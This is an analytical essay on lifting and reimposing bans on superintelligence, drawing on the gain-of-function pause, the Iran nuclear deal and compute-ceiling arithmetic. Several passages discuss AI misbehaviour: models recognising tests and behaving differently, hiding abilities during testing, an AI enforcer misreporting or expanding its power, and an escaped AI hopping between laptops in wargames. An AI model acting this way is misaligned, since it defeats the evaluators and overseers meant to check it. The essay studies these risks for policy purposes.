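Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments that were reasonably likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals.

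The pause was to last until the government had reviewed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced an analysis of about 1,000 pages, and a federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. The White House and the Department of Health and Human Services then wrote the policy, and NIH lifted the pause in December 2017.

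The government lifted the pause on the basis of a new review procedure, although neither the analysis nor the board had found that the paused experiments were safe. A committee in the health department would review risky proposals one at a time and ask, for example, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. This was reasonable because some experiments in the field are much more dangerous than others. But the government could meet its own condition for lifting the pause by finishing a document, regardless of its conclusions about safety.

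Critics said the framework was secretive and too narrow. The department didn't publish the reviewers' names, and only a handful of projects reached them, because the agency funding a project first had to decide that it qualified. The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter. In 2024, the government adopted a broader policy that was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump replaced it with an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until officials had written a new policy. They took more than 14 months to write it, although the order gave them 120 days.

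Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the resulting policy, dated 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if this could significantly harm society. A second category, called "potential" dangerous research, may still receive funding after review by an independent body outside the funding agencies.

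In a hostile blog post, *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, Fleetwood points out that the policy uses the same seven outcomes to define both forbidden projects and those that need review. A project is forbidden if it carries a "substantial risk" of one of these outcomes and goes to review if it "could potentially" produce one. The policy therefore depends on a probability that researchers often can't estimate before doing the experiment. In a commentary, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes case-by-case review of these grey areas because no list could cover every possibility. He also notes that purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves certain foreign entities.

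Nobody can say with confidence whether the US lifted its research pause too early in 2017. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Even if it did, investigators would have to show that the pause would have stopped the research responsible. The 2025 restrictions show that a new government judged the risk differently, but this is weaker evidence that the pause ended too early than an accident would be.

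### The Iran nuclear agreement

From 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed sanctions when it didn't. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need uranium with a few per cent of that isotope, and weapons need about 90 per cent.

In 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. To get the first stage of relief, it had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, cut its stock of uranium to 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67%, and disable the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium.

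The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged whether Iran had taken the required steps. Its inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium. On 16 January 2016 the agency reported that Iran had taken those steps, and the main nuclear-related sanctions ended the same day. The governments had agreed on the consequences in advance, so the sanctions were lifted almost automatically.

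The next stage had a harder condition. More restrictions would end when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, or on 18 October 2023, whichever came first:

Time of lifting = min(time of broader conclusion, 18 October 2023)

An inspector can count declared centrifuges, but the broader conclusion also requires confidence that no undeclared material exists. Auditors looking for hidden aims in an AI face a similar problem. Because the drafters used the word "or", the safety finding could lift the restrictions earlier but couldn't delay their lifting. If they had used "and", as in the sample clause, the restrictions would have lasted until the later of the two times, which could have meant indefinitely.

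The IAEA had not reached the broader conclusion by the 2023 date, but UN restrictions on Iran's missile activities expired anyway. The European Union kept its own sanctions because Iran was breaking the agreement.

The Iran nuclear agreement had already broken down for a different reason. The United States withdrew in May 2018, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Trump objected that important limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles. These were serious objections to the conditions themselves, not to Iran's compliance with them. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. Supporters of the deal blame the withdrawal, while critics say it shows how quickly Iran could expand a programme it had been allowed to keep.

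The way back was unusually strong. United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* sets out the procedure, known as snapback:

1. A participant notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day period begins.
3. Unless the Council votes to continue the relief, the earlier sanctions return.

Normally, Russia or China can veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep the relief, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The Europeans had little time left, because the resolution containing the procedure was due to expire on 18 October.

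Russia and China say the sanctions never legally returned. They argue that the United States abandoned the deal and that the Europeans also violated it, so none of them had the right to use its procedures. France denies breaking the agreement. The drafters made the return of sanctions automatic, but governments could still dispute whether anyone had validly triggered it.

Monitoring required ordinary votes, which Russia and China could block. In September 2026, they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, whose members the Council had never approved, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The United States then sought a replacement, Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

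The sanctions also couldn't restore inspectors' knowledge of Iran's uranium stock. The last verified stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. France says this is more than ten times the amount that makes a nuclear device possible (Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يقر بحث تنفيذ عقوبات إيران* (2026)). The IAEA lost access to key sites after Israeli and American strikes in June 2025, and another war began in February 2026. In October, the agency's director was still asking Iran to let inspectors verify the material (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

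### Precision, independence and timing

| What people eased | Condition | Judge | Timing, on later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1975 | Better evaluation of hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists in the field | Early on the evidence of 1975, but no known harm |
| DNA guidelines, 1979 | A "substantiated change" in assessed risks | NIH and its parent department, after public hearings | Probably about two years late |
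| Pathogen funding pause, 2017 | A new policy | US officials | Disputed |
| Iran sanctions, 2016 | Counted and weighed limits | IAEA for the facts, governments for the rest | Iran kept the nuclear limits until after the US withdrawal |

The Iran agreement had the most precise condition and the most independent judge, yet it lasted less than three years in its original form. The IAEA's findings were enough to start sanctions relief but couldn't oblige the United States to continue it. NIH had a clear conflict of interest and vague conditions, but its decisions caused no known disaster. That may be mostly because recombinant DNA in E. coli K-12 turned out to be fairly safe. If the technology had been dangerous, the Asilomar vote could still have released it.

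The cases also differed in what happened when nobody acted. The 1976 guidelines stayed in force while officials argued, which caused needless delay. The Iran agreement lifted restrictions on a set date in 2023 without any finding of safety. Snapback restored restrictions unless the Council agreed otherwise, so disagreement in the Council brought them back. If a ban stays in force when its judges disagree, the monitors' mandate would have to stay in force too.

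Three cases can't establish how often conditional bans succeed. These are well known partly because they caused public fights, and a different selection, such as bans that people forgot, might show a different pattern. People or human institutions made the judgments in all three, so the cases provide no direct evidence about whether an AI would judge better.

These technologies also couldn't act against the ban themselves. Iran could hide centrifuges from inspectors, but the centrifuges couldn't hide themselves or persuade inspectors to leave. Rowe and Martin could rely on polyoma to infect mice the same way inside a sealed laboratory as outside. Auditors can't rely on an AI model in this way if it recognises when someone is testing it, because it may behave differently outside the test.

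## Whether the research needed to lift a ban can go on under it

A conditional ban on superintelligence ends when someone shows that the technology is safe. Some of the research needed to show this would use or create the systems the ban forbids. The bootstrapping problem is that if the ban covers this research, no one can gather the evidence needed to end the ban, but exempting the research may let people build the dangerous system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Rowe and Martin could test recombinant DNA with a virus not known to make people ill, but superintelligence has no obvious harmless stand-in.

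Goertzel's AI Nanny had to prevent threatening technologies and also hand over to a more intelligent AI. In the comments under Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a LessWrong post about Goertzel's essay, a user called jimrandomh pointed out that the better AI would itself be a threatening technology, and that preparing it would take research and prototypes. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant to forbid only "unauthorized/unsupervised" progress. That reading removes the contradiction, but it turns the ban into a licensing system in which somebody has to decide who gets a licence.

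The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a similar difficulty. They suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. Researchers could build that record under the treaty, but only on systems it allows, so they would have to reach that agreement before anyone had tried the methods on a superintelligence.

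### What researchers can do below the ceiling

Theory and proof methods need the least training compute, so a limit on it hardly affects them. People can study the mathematics of goals, or verify an operating system, without training a large model. A ban on algorithm research might affect them, though, because a better theory of learning could also show how to train models with less compute.

Other work needs a capable model but not a new one. For example, auditors can plant defects in an existing model and test whether their tools find them. The draft treaty would allow this. It would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. It would forbid training those models further with more than 10^23 FLOP, but planting a defect takes far less. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each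 token, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 1/2,400 of the limit.

What safety researchers can study depends on when the ban begins. A later start gives them better models to examine, but it also leaves everyone else with more dangerous models.

Researchers may need a system above the ceiling to answer some questions. If a failure occurs only in AIs that can outwit their testers, researchers can't observe it in weaker AIs. They can train a weaker AI to imitate the failure, but that raises the same doubt as planted defects do.

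### How far findings carry over to stronger models

Developers can estimate a large model's average error fairly well from a series of small models, because a neural network's performance follows a power law in training compute. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) also cites a re-analysis that used better measurements and found that abilities which had seemed to emerge suddenly had grown gradually.

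Behaviour seems to carry over less reliably. For instance, OpenAI's encouraging alignment results for GPT-6 Astra did not carry over to its immediate successor. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI may have changed the training as well.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives reasons to expect alignment to get worse as AIs approach superintelligence. They will act more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options unlike anything in their training, and be clever enough to draw strange lessons from that training. A weaker model may show none of these problems because it lacks the abilities that cause them.

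A safety method that is likely to work on the next generation of models may still fail a few generations later. If it has a 75% chance of continuing to work with each new generation, it has a 56% chance of lasting two generations and a 24% chance of lasting five. Researchers who can test each generation will notice when the method breaks and can try to repair it. Under a fixed ceiling, they would have to decide in advance whether to rely on it for all five.

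### Whether a pause harms alignment research

One of Belrose's main objections to a pause is that it would hinder the research needed to lift it. Researchers make progress by watching how a model behaves, correcting it and watching again, and a pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as evidence of what happens without capable models. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and by Belrose's account their theories were at best little help and at worst misleading.

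Events since then support part of this argument. Stronger models have let researchers observe behavior they could not have seen in GPT-4, such as hundreds of agents breaking into another company. But Belrose also found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned, and thought alignment research was far from "behind" capabilities. The failures of 2026 make that optimism harder to share. The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker now, because a ban today would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4.

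A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* doubted that safety research needs larger models, and added that such a need would count against any slowdown, however well governments carried it out. A reply to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has worked on theoretical alignment. If a pause showed that researchers needed stronger AIs, governments could end it and raise capabilities slowly.

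That is a good reply, since ending a pause is much easier than undoing a disaster. But officials might not recognise when to end the pause. If alignment research stalled under a ban, they couldn't tell from the lack of results whether the problem was very hard or the researchers lacked the right models.

### The dispute over automated alignment research

Several AI companies have hoped to use AIs to do the research. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, OpenAI aimed to build language models that could produce alignment research at a human level, which human researchers would then review. OpenAI has since disbanded the team responsible, but Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automating this research was still a key focus for Anthropic's alignment researchers.

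Plan A depends on research continuing during its pause. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. So with AI capabilities paused at the level of the best human experts, AIs would contribute tens of billions of researcher-years. Alexander asks how anyone would know that these AIs were safe, which he calls "a sort of bootstraps problem". He answers that they would be similar enough to present AIs for present alignment methods to mostly work, and that the plan relies on containing them in case the methods don't.

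*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft, published with the scenario, that explains why a developer might stop at about this level. Weaker AIs would speed up safety research less, and stronger ones would probably add little because people would have to delay the work until they understood it well enough to trust it. The draft concerns a single company with a lead of at most a year, but the point about human understanding also applies to a longer pause.

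Scher and colleagues give two arguments against relying on early AGIs to solve alignment. First, early AGIs might not be able to do so quickly, and although more capable ones would have a better chance, building them risks the catastrophe the research is meant to prevent. Second, the plan needs early AGIs to be either aligned or useful despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either. They allow that a much more cautious version might work, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

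The two sides disagree about whether AIs can solve alignment at a level of ability where people can still run them safely. Plan A depends on this being possible, and Scher and colleagues fear that it isn't. Nobody can measure in advance how capable AIs must be to solve alignment, or how capable they can become before people can no longer run them safely.

The roadmap suggests that an AI capable of studying alignment may also be able to design a more powerful successor, because the AI at its stopping point must be able to automate both safety work and AI research and development. The treaty aims to halt progress before anyone builds such an AI, so it would forbid the AI that Plan A depends on for its research.

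Even trustworthy AIs would produce more research than people could read. Suppose 10 billion researcher-years yield ten pages each, and 10,000 human reviewers each read 20,000 pages a year. They would need 500 years to read everything. Machine-checked proofs would help with some of it. Alexander's best case is a new, more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove to be aligned, though people would still have to check the specification.

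Automation is most promising for experiments, where results are easier to check. Owen Cotton-Barratt's work, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, treats designing and running alignment experiments as a separate type of automated work. The agents that repaired known faults in small open models did this type of work with benchmarks to guide them. Questions about what an AI should value have no such benchmark. In a reply under the AI Futures Project announcement, one of Plan A's authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and wished the team had considered it more carefully. He hopes that many people would have years to make progress while working with roughly human-level AIs.

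### Making people more capable instead

Some people would rather rely on enhanced humans. The roadmap considers whole brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) the most viable form of enhancement, because it would let human minds work at the speed of AIs. It suggests, with very low confidence, that emulation might take three to five years. But this assumes a vast effort, perhaps costing trillions of dollars, and a great deal of work by fairly powerful AIs. People might therefore need AIs above the ceiling to get enhanced humans.

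A ban could also block this route directly. Brain emulation would probably need maps of the connections between brain cells, and the draft treaty might restrict this mapping, called connectomics, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Biological enhancement wouldn't need a digital copy of a brain, but the roadmap calls it even more speculative for adults. Enhanced researchers could build forbidden AI, so this route needs safeguards too.

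### Exceptions to the ban and how they leak

A ban could let a few licensed laboratories work above its ceiling. Inspectors would have few sites to watch, and researchers would be fairly easy to track, since the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But a researcher who learns that a method works can take the idea elsewhere, and anyone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train it. A government could also use a licence as cover for keeping an expert team and thousands of chips ready in case the ban collapsed. Belrose adds that requiring official approval would slow safety research, much as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

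Licensed work also raises the question of secrecy. Plan A would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this publication the main mechanism for deciding on regulation. Outsiders could find mistakes and dangerous practices, but a secret project could read the same publications. A reply under Mowshowitz's post defends the plan, saying that such a project would struggle to stay undetected and struggle even more to use the legal expert-level AIs. That offers some protection, but a secret project could copy a published training method without those AIs. The draft treaty instead forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research, which would leave fewer outsiders to check it.

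Exempting research by its purpose would allow any work meant to improve safety, but Belrose gives a good reason to distrust the label "safety research". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, advanced alignment but also helped turn hard-to-control language models into useful assistants. A company could describe almost any improvement in following instructions as safety research.

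The draft treaty would instead judge research by its effects, restricting whatever would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade inspection. That closes the loophole but could forbid valuable safety work. For example, if interpretability researchers discovered which parts of a network did nothing useful, developers might learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *We're not ready* describes a hypothetical pause on general improvements beyond the current state of the art. Under such a pause, researchers could study present models freely but might still discover something that made later models cheaper to train.

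Small leaks matter because better algorithms weaken the limit for everyone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The largest chip cluster their treaty would leave unmonitored has 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would need about two years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. After four more years of progress at that rate, it could train an equally capable model in nine days. Sometimes much of the progress comes from a single idea. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress.

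The AI enforcer could also do the research itself. It would already be more capable than people, so nobody else would need to exceed the ceiling. But a commenter under Althaus's post noted that an AI smarter than humans could presumably write one smarter than itself. Goertzel's guardian is strongly inhibited from rapidly changing its own intelligence, but that inhibition doesn't clearly cover building a separate successor. A badly designed enforcer could use safety research as a pretext for increasing its power, or report indefinitely that the problem remained unsolved. This seems the weakest exception, because people would have no equally capable researchers to check the results.

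### Three ceilings

A ban that loosens in steps needs fewer exceptions for research, because each new limit lets researchers study somewhat stronger systems before anyone goes further. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggests halting progress at each level until there is broad agreement that people have a solid scientific understanding of the strongest existing AIs.

As an invented example, suppose regulators set successive ceilings at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They measure how often models break a rule and how often the models recognise that they are being tested. The last column assumes that models never break rules in tests they recognise.

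| Training compute | Rule broken, all tests | Tests recognised | Rule broken, unrecognised tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 2% | 1.02% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.5% | 60% | 1.25% |

Under the first ceiling, the overall rate halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Regulators predict 0.5% at 10^25 FLOP, raise the ceiling, and measure exactly that rate. The same trend gives 0.25% at 10^26 FLOP, so they might feel confident about raising the ceiling again.

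However, the rate of bad behaviour in tests that the models don't recognise rose from 1.02% to 1.25%. The overall rate fell only because the models recognised more tests. The evidence therefore no longer supports the next ceiling, even though the prediction came true. Before going further, regulators would need tests that the models couldn't recognise, or good evidence from inside the models.

Better algorithms can also allow more capable AI under the same compute ceiling. If researchers spend five years at each level while algorithms improve threefold a year, the same compute will produce what once took 243 times as much, a gain of more than two of the planned tenfold steps. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by restricting algorithm research. Plan A limits capability instead, so better algorithms wouldn't raise its ceiling in the same way, but a developer could get round it with a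 model that hid its abilities during testing. Each higher ceiling would also give a country that later broke the agreement a better starting point.

Suppose regulators solve these problems and allow models at 10^26 FLOP, which then do research that their examiners can't fully follow. If the examiners notice only half the violations, a measured rate of 0.25% means a true rate of 0.5%. The examiners can't correct for this unless they know what share they miss, and finding that out requires a better examiner. A clean record under the third ceiling would therefore be weak evidence about superintelligence, whose work people would understand even less.

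## Whether a lifted ban can be put back

Raising a ceiling based on weak evidence is less risky if regulators can lower it again. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, is about wild land that someone could develop now or later but could not restore afterwards. Developing the land ends the chance to act on anything people learn later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss makes early development less worthwhile, even for people who don't mind risk.

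The same reasoning applies to a ban. Suppose regulators think there is a 10% chance that a technology is unsafe. A safe technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one causes a loss of 100. If the regulators wait one period, they learn whether the technology is safe.

- Lifting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- Waiting, then lifting only if the technology is safe, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

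Waiting is better because it gives up benefits worth 9 on average to avoid an expected loss of 10. If the chance of "unsafe" were below about 9%, lifting now would be better. Between 9% and 17%, lifting now has a positive value but waiting has a higher one, so regulators who only checked whether the benefits exceeded the harm would lift the ban too soon.

If regulators could put the ban back quickly enough to cut the loss from 100 to 20, lifting now would be worth 18 − 2 = 16. In this example, re-imposition needs only a one-in-eight chance of working to make lifting now as good as waiting. But if the loss from an unsafe technology were 1,000, re-imposition would have to work about 93% of the time. For superintelligence, where the loss could include everyone's lives, re-imposition is a good reason to lift early only if it is almost certain to work.

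The example also assumes that people learn something while they wait. If they learnt nothing, lifting the ban a period later would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so once they had waited they would never lift it, and lifting it now would be better. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether safety research can continue under the ban.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Waiting may also carry risks. If there is a 1% chance that a secret project causes a disaster valued at -100 during the wait, the value of waiting falls from 9 to 8, which equals the value of lifting the ban now.

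Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose it would raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, but has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if:

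(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. The best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. It is longest when progress is moderate, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

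These calculations count only people already alive. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be justified in theory if future generations count as well. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expects people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration, and a reply defends studying this one moral perspective without endorsing it overall. Even someone whose own lifespan is at stake may reject Bostrom's conclusion. *Full speed ahead*, a critique by a 58-year-old who fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

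A pause just before deployment has one advantage under Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, because people could study the finished system before taking the step that is hardest to reverse. But the system would already exist, so a spy could steal it or a careless employee could leak it before they decided whether to deploy it.

The value of a delay also depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose rapid development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research before development reduces this to 8%, provided the research is productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling. The figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't establish how long a real pause should last.

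### How quickly others catch up

A lifted ban is easiest to put back while only a few developers have the technology. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread the technology further. In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it estimated the average lag at about three months. Benchmark scores may overstate open models' abilities if developers train for the tests, and the lag could have changed since. But if it is close to three months, similar open models would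 appear before a year-long trial of a new closed model ended, unless the ban still covered their developers.

Nobody can recall published weights. DeepSeek-R1's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Regulators could order websites to delete the weights, but they couldn't find every private copy.

Keeping the weights secret slows the spread but doesn't stop it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that much Chinese progress comes from copying American ideas. Competitors can see which products succeed and can train their own models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American companies. If he is right, stopping the leader would slow everyone else and make the ban easier to reimpose, but competitors would keep what they had already copied.

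Existing models can also remain dangerous after training stops. Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Reinstating a ban removes step hazard while the ban lasts, but state hazard continues for as long as people run the model. If state hazard is 0.01 per month, the probability of a catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

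The AI Futures Project has seen a similar problem in its role-playing exercises. In about four of roughly 100 games, an escaped AI frightened governments into shutting down most of the world's data centres. The AI kept moving between laptops, while the United States, China or both ran secret projects on smuggled chips. The players decide what happens, so the results are weak evidence of how likely this is, but they illustrate how a re-imposed ban on large data centres might miss AI running on laptops or in secret projects.

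### A compute limit gets out of date

A re-imposed ban also needs a new limit, because algorithms improve over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold gain each year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

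If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that needs the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP today will fit under its monitoring threshold of 10^22 after:

ln 100 / ln g years

The table includes a sixfold gain, slightly above the top of that interval. If regulators lifted the ban for three years, they would need the limit in the last column to stop the same capabilities as before.

| Yearly gain | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough | Equivalent of 10^24 FLOP after three years |
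|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If the gain is sixfold, restoring the old rules after three years would leave equally capable models exempt even from monitoring. Regulators could lower both limits but would then have to watch much smaller sites. The largest chip cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored cost only about $500,000 in 2025.

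Small projects may be less dangerous than the average gain suggests, because some improvements work only at large scale. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post also argues that sudden leaps in design that work with far less compute than frontier systems use have been rare. That makes a gradual decline easier to plan for, but regulators still wouldn't know in advance whether they had three years or eight.

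### What people can forget

The spread of knowledge isn't always permanent. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons because designing them depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Weapons designers told them that good judgement took years to develop alongside experienced colleagues. If the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to rediscover much of what they knew.

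History gives the argument some support. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after the war to test one. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so the delays weren't due to missing skill alone. An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence against the argument, because a few physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design from public sources in about three years.

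Building AI also depends on tacit knowledge. Engineers learn from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together, which data to use and why a training run has gone wrong. Making advanced chips probably depends on such knowledge even more. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can produce them. If those factories closed for a generation, restarting them could be very slow.

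However, a trained model differs from a bomb because its weights contain the results of that skill. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can use the model without knowing how its developers trained it. If the model is good at AI research, it could also supply some of the experience its new owners lack. Forgetting is also slow, so it might strengthen a ban that had already lasted for decades but would be little help to regulators who discovered a dangerous fault six months after lifting one.

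### Making a lifting easier to reverse

Loosening a ban in steps makes a mistake easier to reverse, provided the wait between steps is long enough to reveal problems but ends before rivals spread the same technology.

Regulators could also let people use a model while forbidding anyone to publish its weights. Users would send requests to the company's servers, and the company could switch the model off for everyone if it turned out to be dangerous. A thief could still take the weights, and outside researchers would have a harder time examining the model. Letting selected researchers examine it inside a secure laboratory would make their work easier, though each additional visitor creates another opportunity for a leak.

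Inspection should continue after a ban ends, because finding chips again would be much harder than keeping track of them. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre. That is modest compared with the value of knowing what to shut down. Permissions that expire unless renewed would also help, because the ban would return by default, as the UN sanctions on Iran did.

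Measures for restoring a ban work best before people depend on the technology. Once hospitals and factories depend on a model, switching it off does immediate harm, while the danger of leaving it on may remain uncertain. Officials may then leave it running even though they have the legal and technical means to stop it.

### Destroying the new data centres

Under Plan A, countries would keep building data centres while holding AI below a capability ceiling, so if the deal collapsed, they could race to superintelligence much faster than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 and only about a month from it in 2033.

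*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates the effect of the extra hardware. In this essay, published on Forethought's newsletter as *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson starts from the scenario's own figures. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. After n tenfold increases, the speed-up is:

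5^n

That gives a factor of 25 in 2033 and about 600 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate, because an international body would decide which published discoveries were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all of them at once.

The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres, leaving roughly the hardware that existed before the deal. The scenario describes two methods:

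- Chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country.
- The United States would put its new data centres in a place such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a place such as Canada. The rival could seize them with less risk of a wider war, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if it makes economic sense, and Kokotajlo says another country could take Canada's place.

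Davidson has three more serious concerns. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the explosion could be over. The violator could disable the chips' shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Most of all, he doubts that governments would give the order. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres too.

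To prevent quick rebuilding, countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. The punishment might even widen the violator's lead. In 2040, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides lost their new data centres.

Kokotajlo replies that the damage is deliberate, because countries should destroy data centres only to stop something they fear even more, and settle lesser disputes through diplomacy. He accepts that they might be too afraid of the damage to act when a rival claimed to have a safe path to superintelligence. But by then they would have examined the evidence for several years and would presumably think the danger was moderate, which he considers much better than the present situation.

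That is a reasonable defence against an open violation but offers little protection against false lifting. Officials would have no reason to destroy anything until the danger became obvious, which might be too late if the failure was hidden. Kokotajlo himself says regulators approving something dangerous is the group's "number one concern".

### Chips or algorithms

Davidson would initially do the opposite of Plan A, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting algorithms improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, countries would have to spend time building hardware before they could race at full speed. He argues partly from option value, since people can easily build more hardware later but would be very reluctant to destroy what they had already built.

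Kokotajlo replies that "you can't really uninvent algorithms", whereas people can destroy a data centre. New algorithms may also break the methods that keep AIs safe. Plenty of extra hardware, by contrast, would let developers use safer designs without slowing down much, even if an alignment method needed ten times as much compute.

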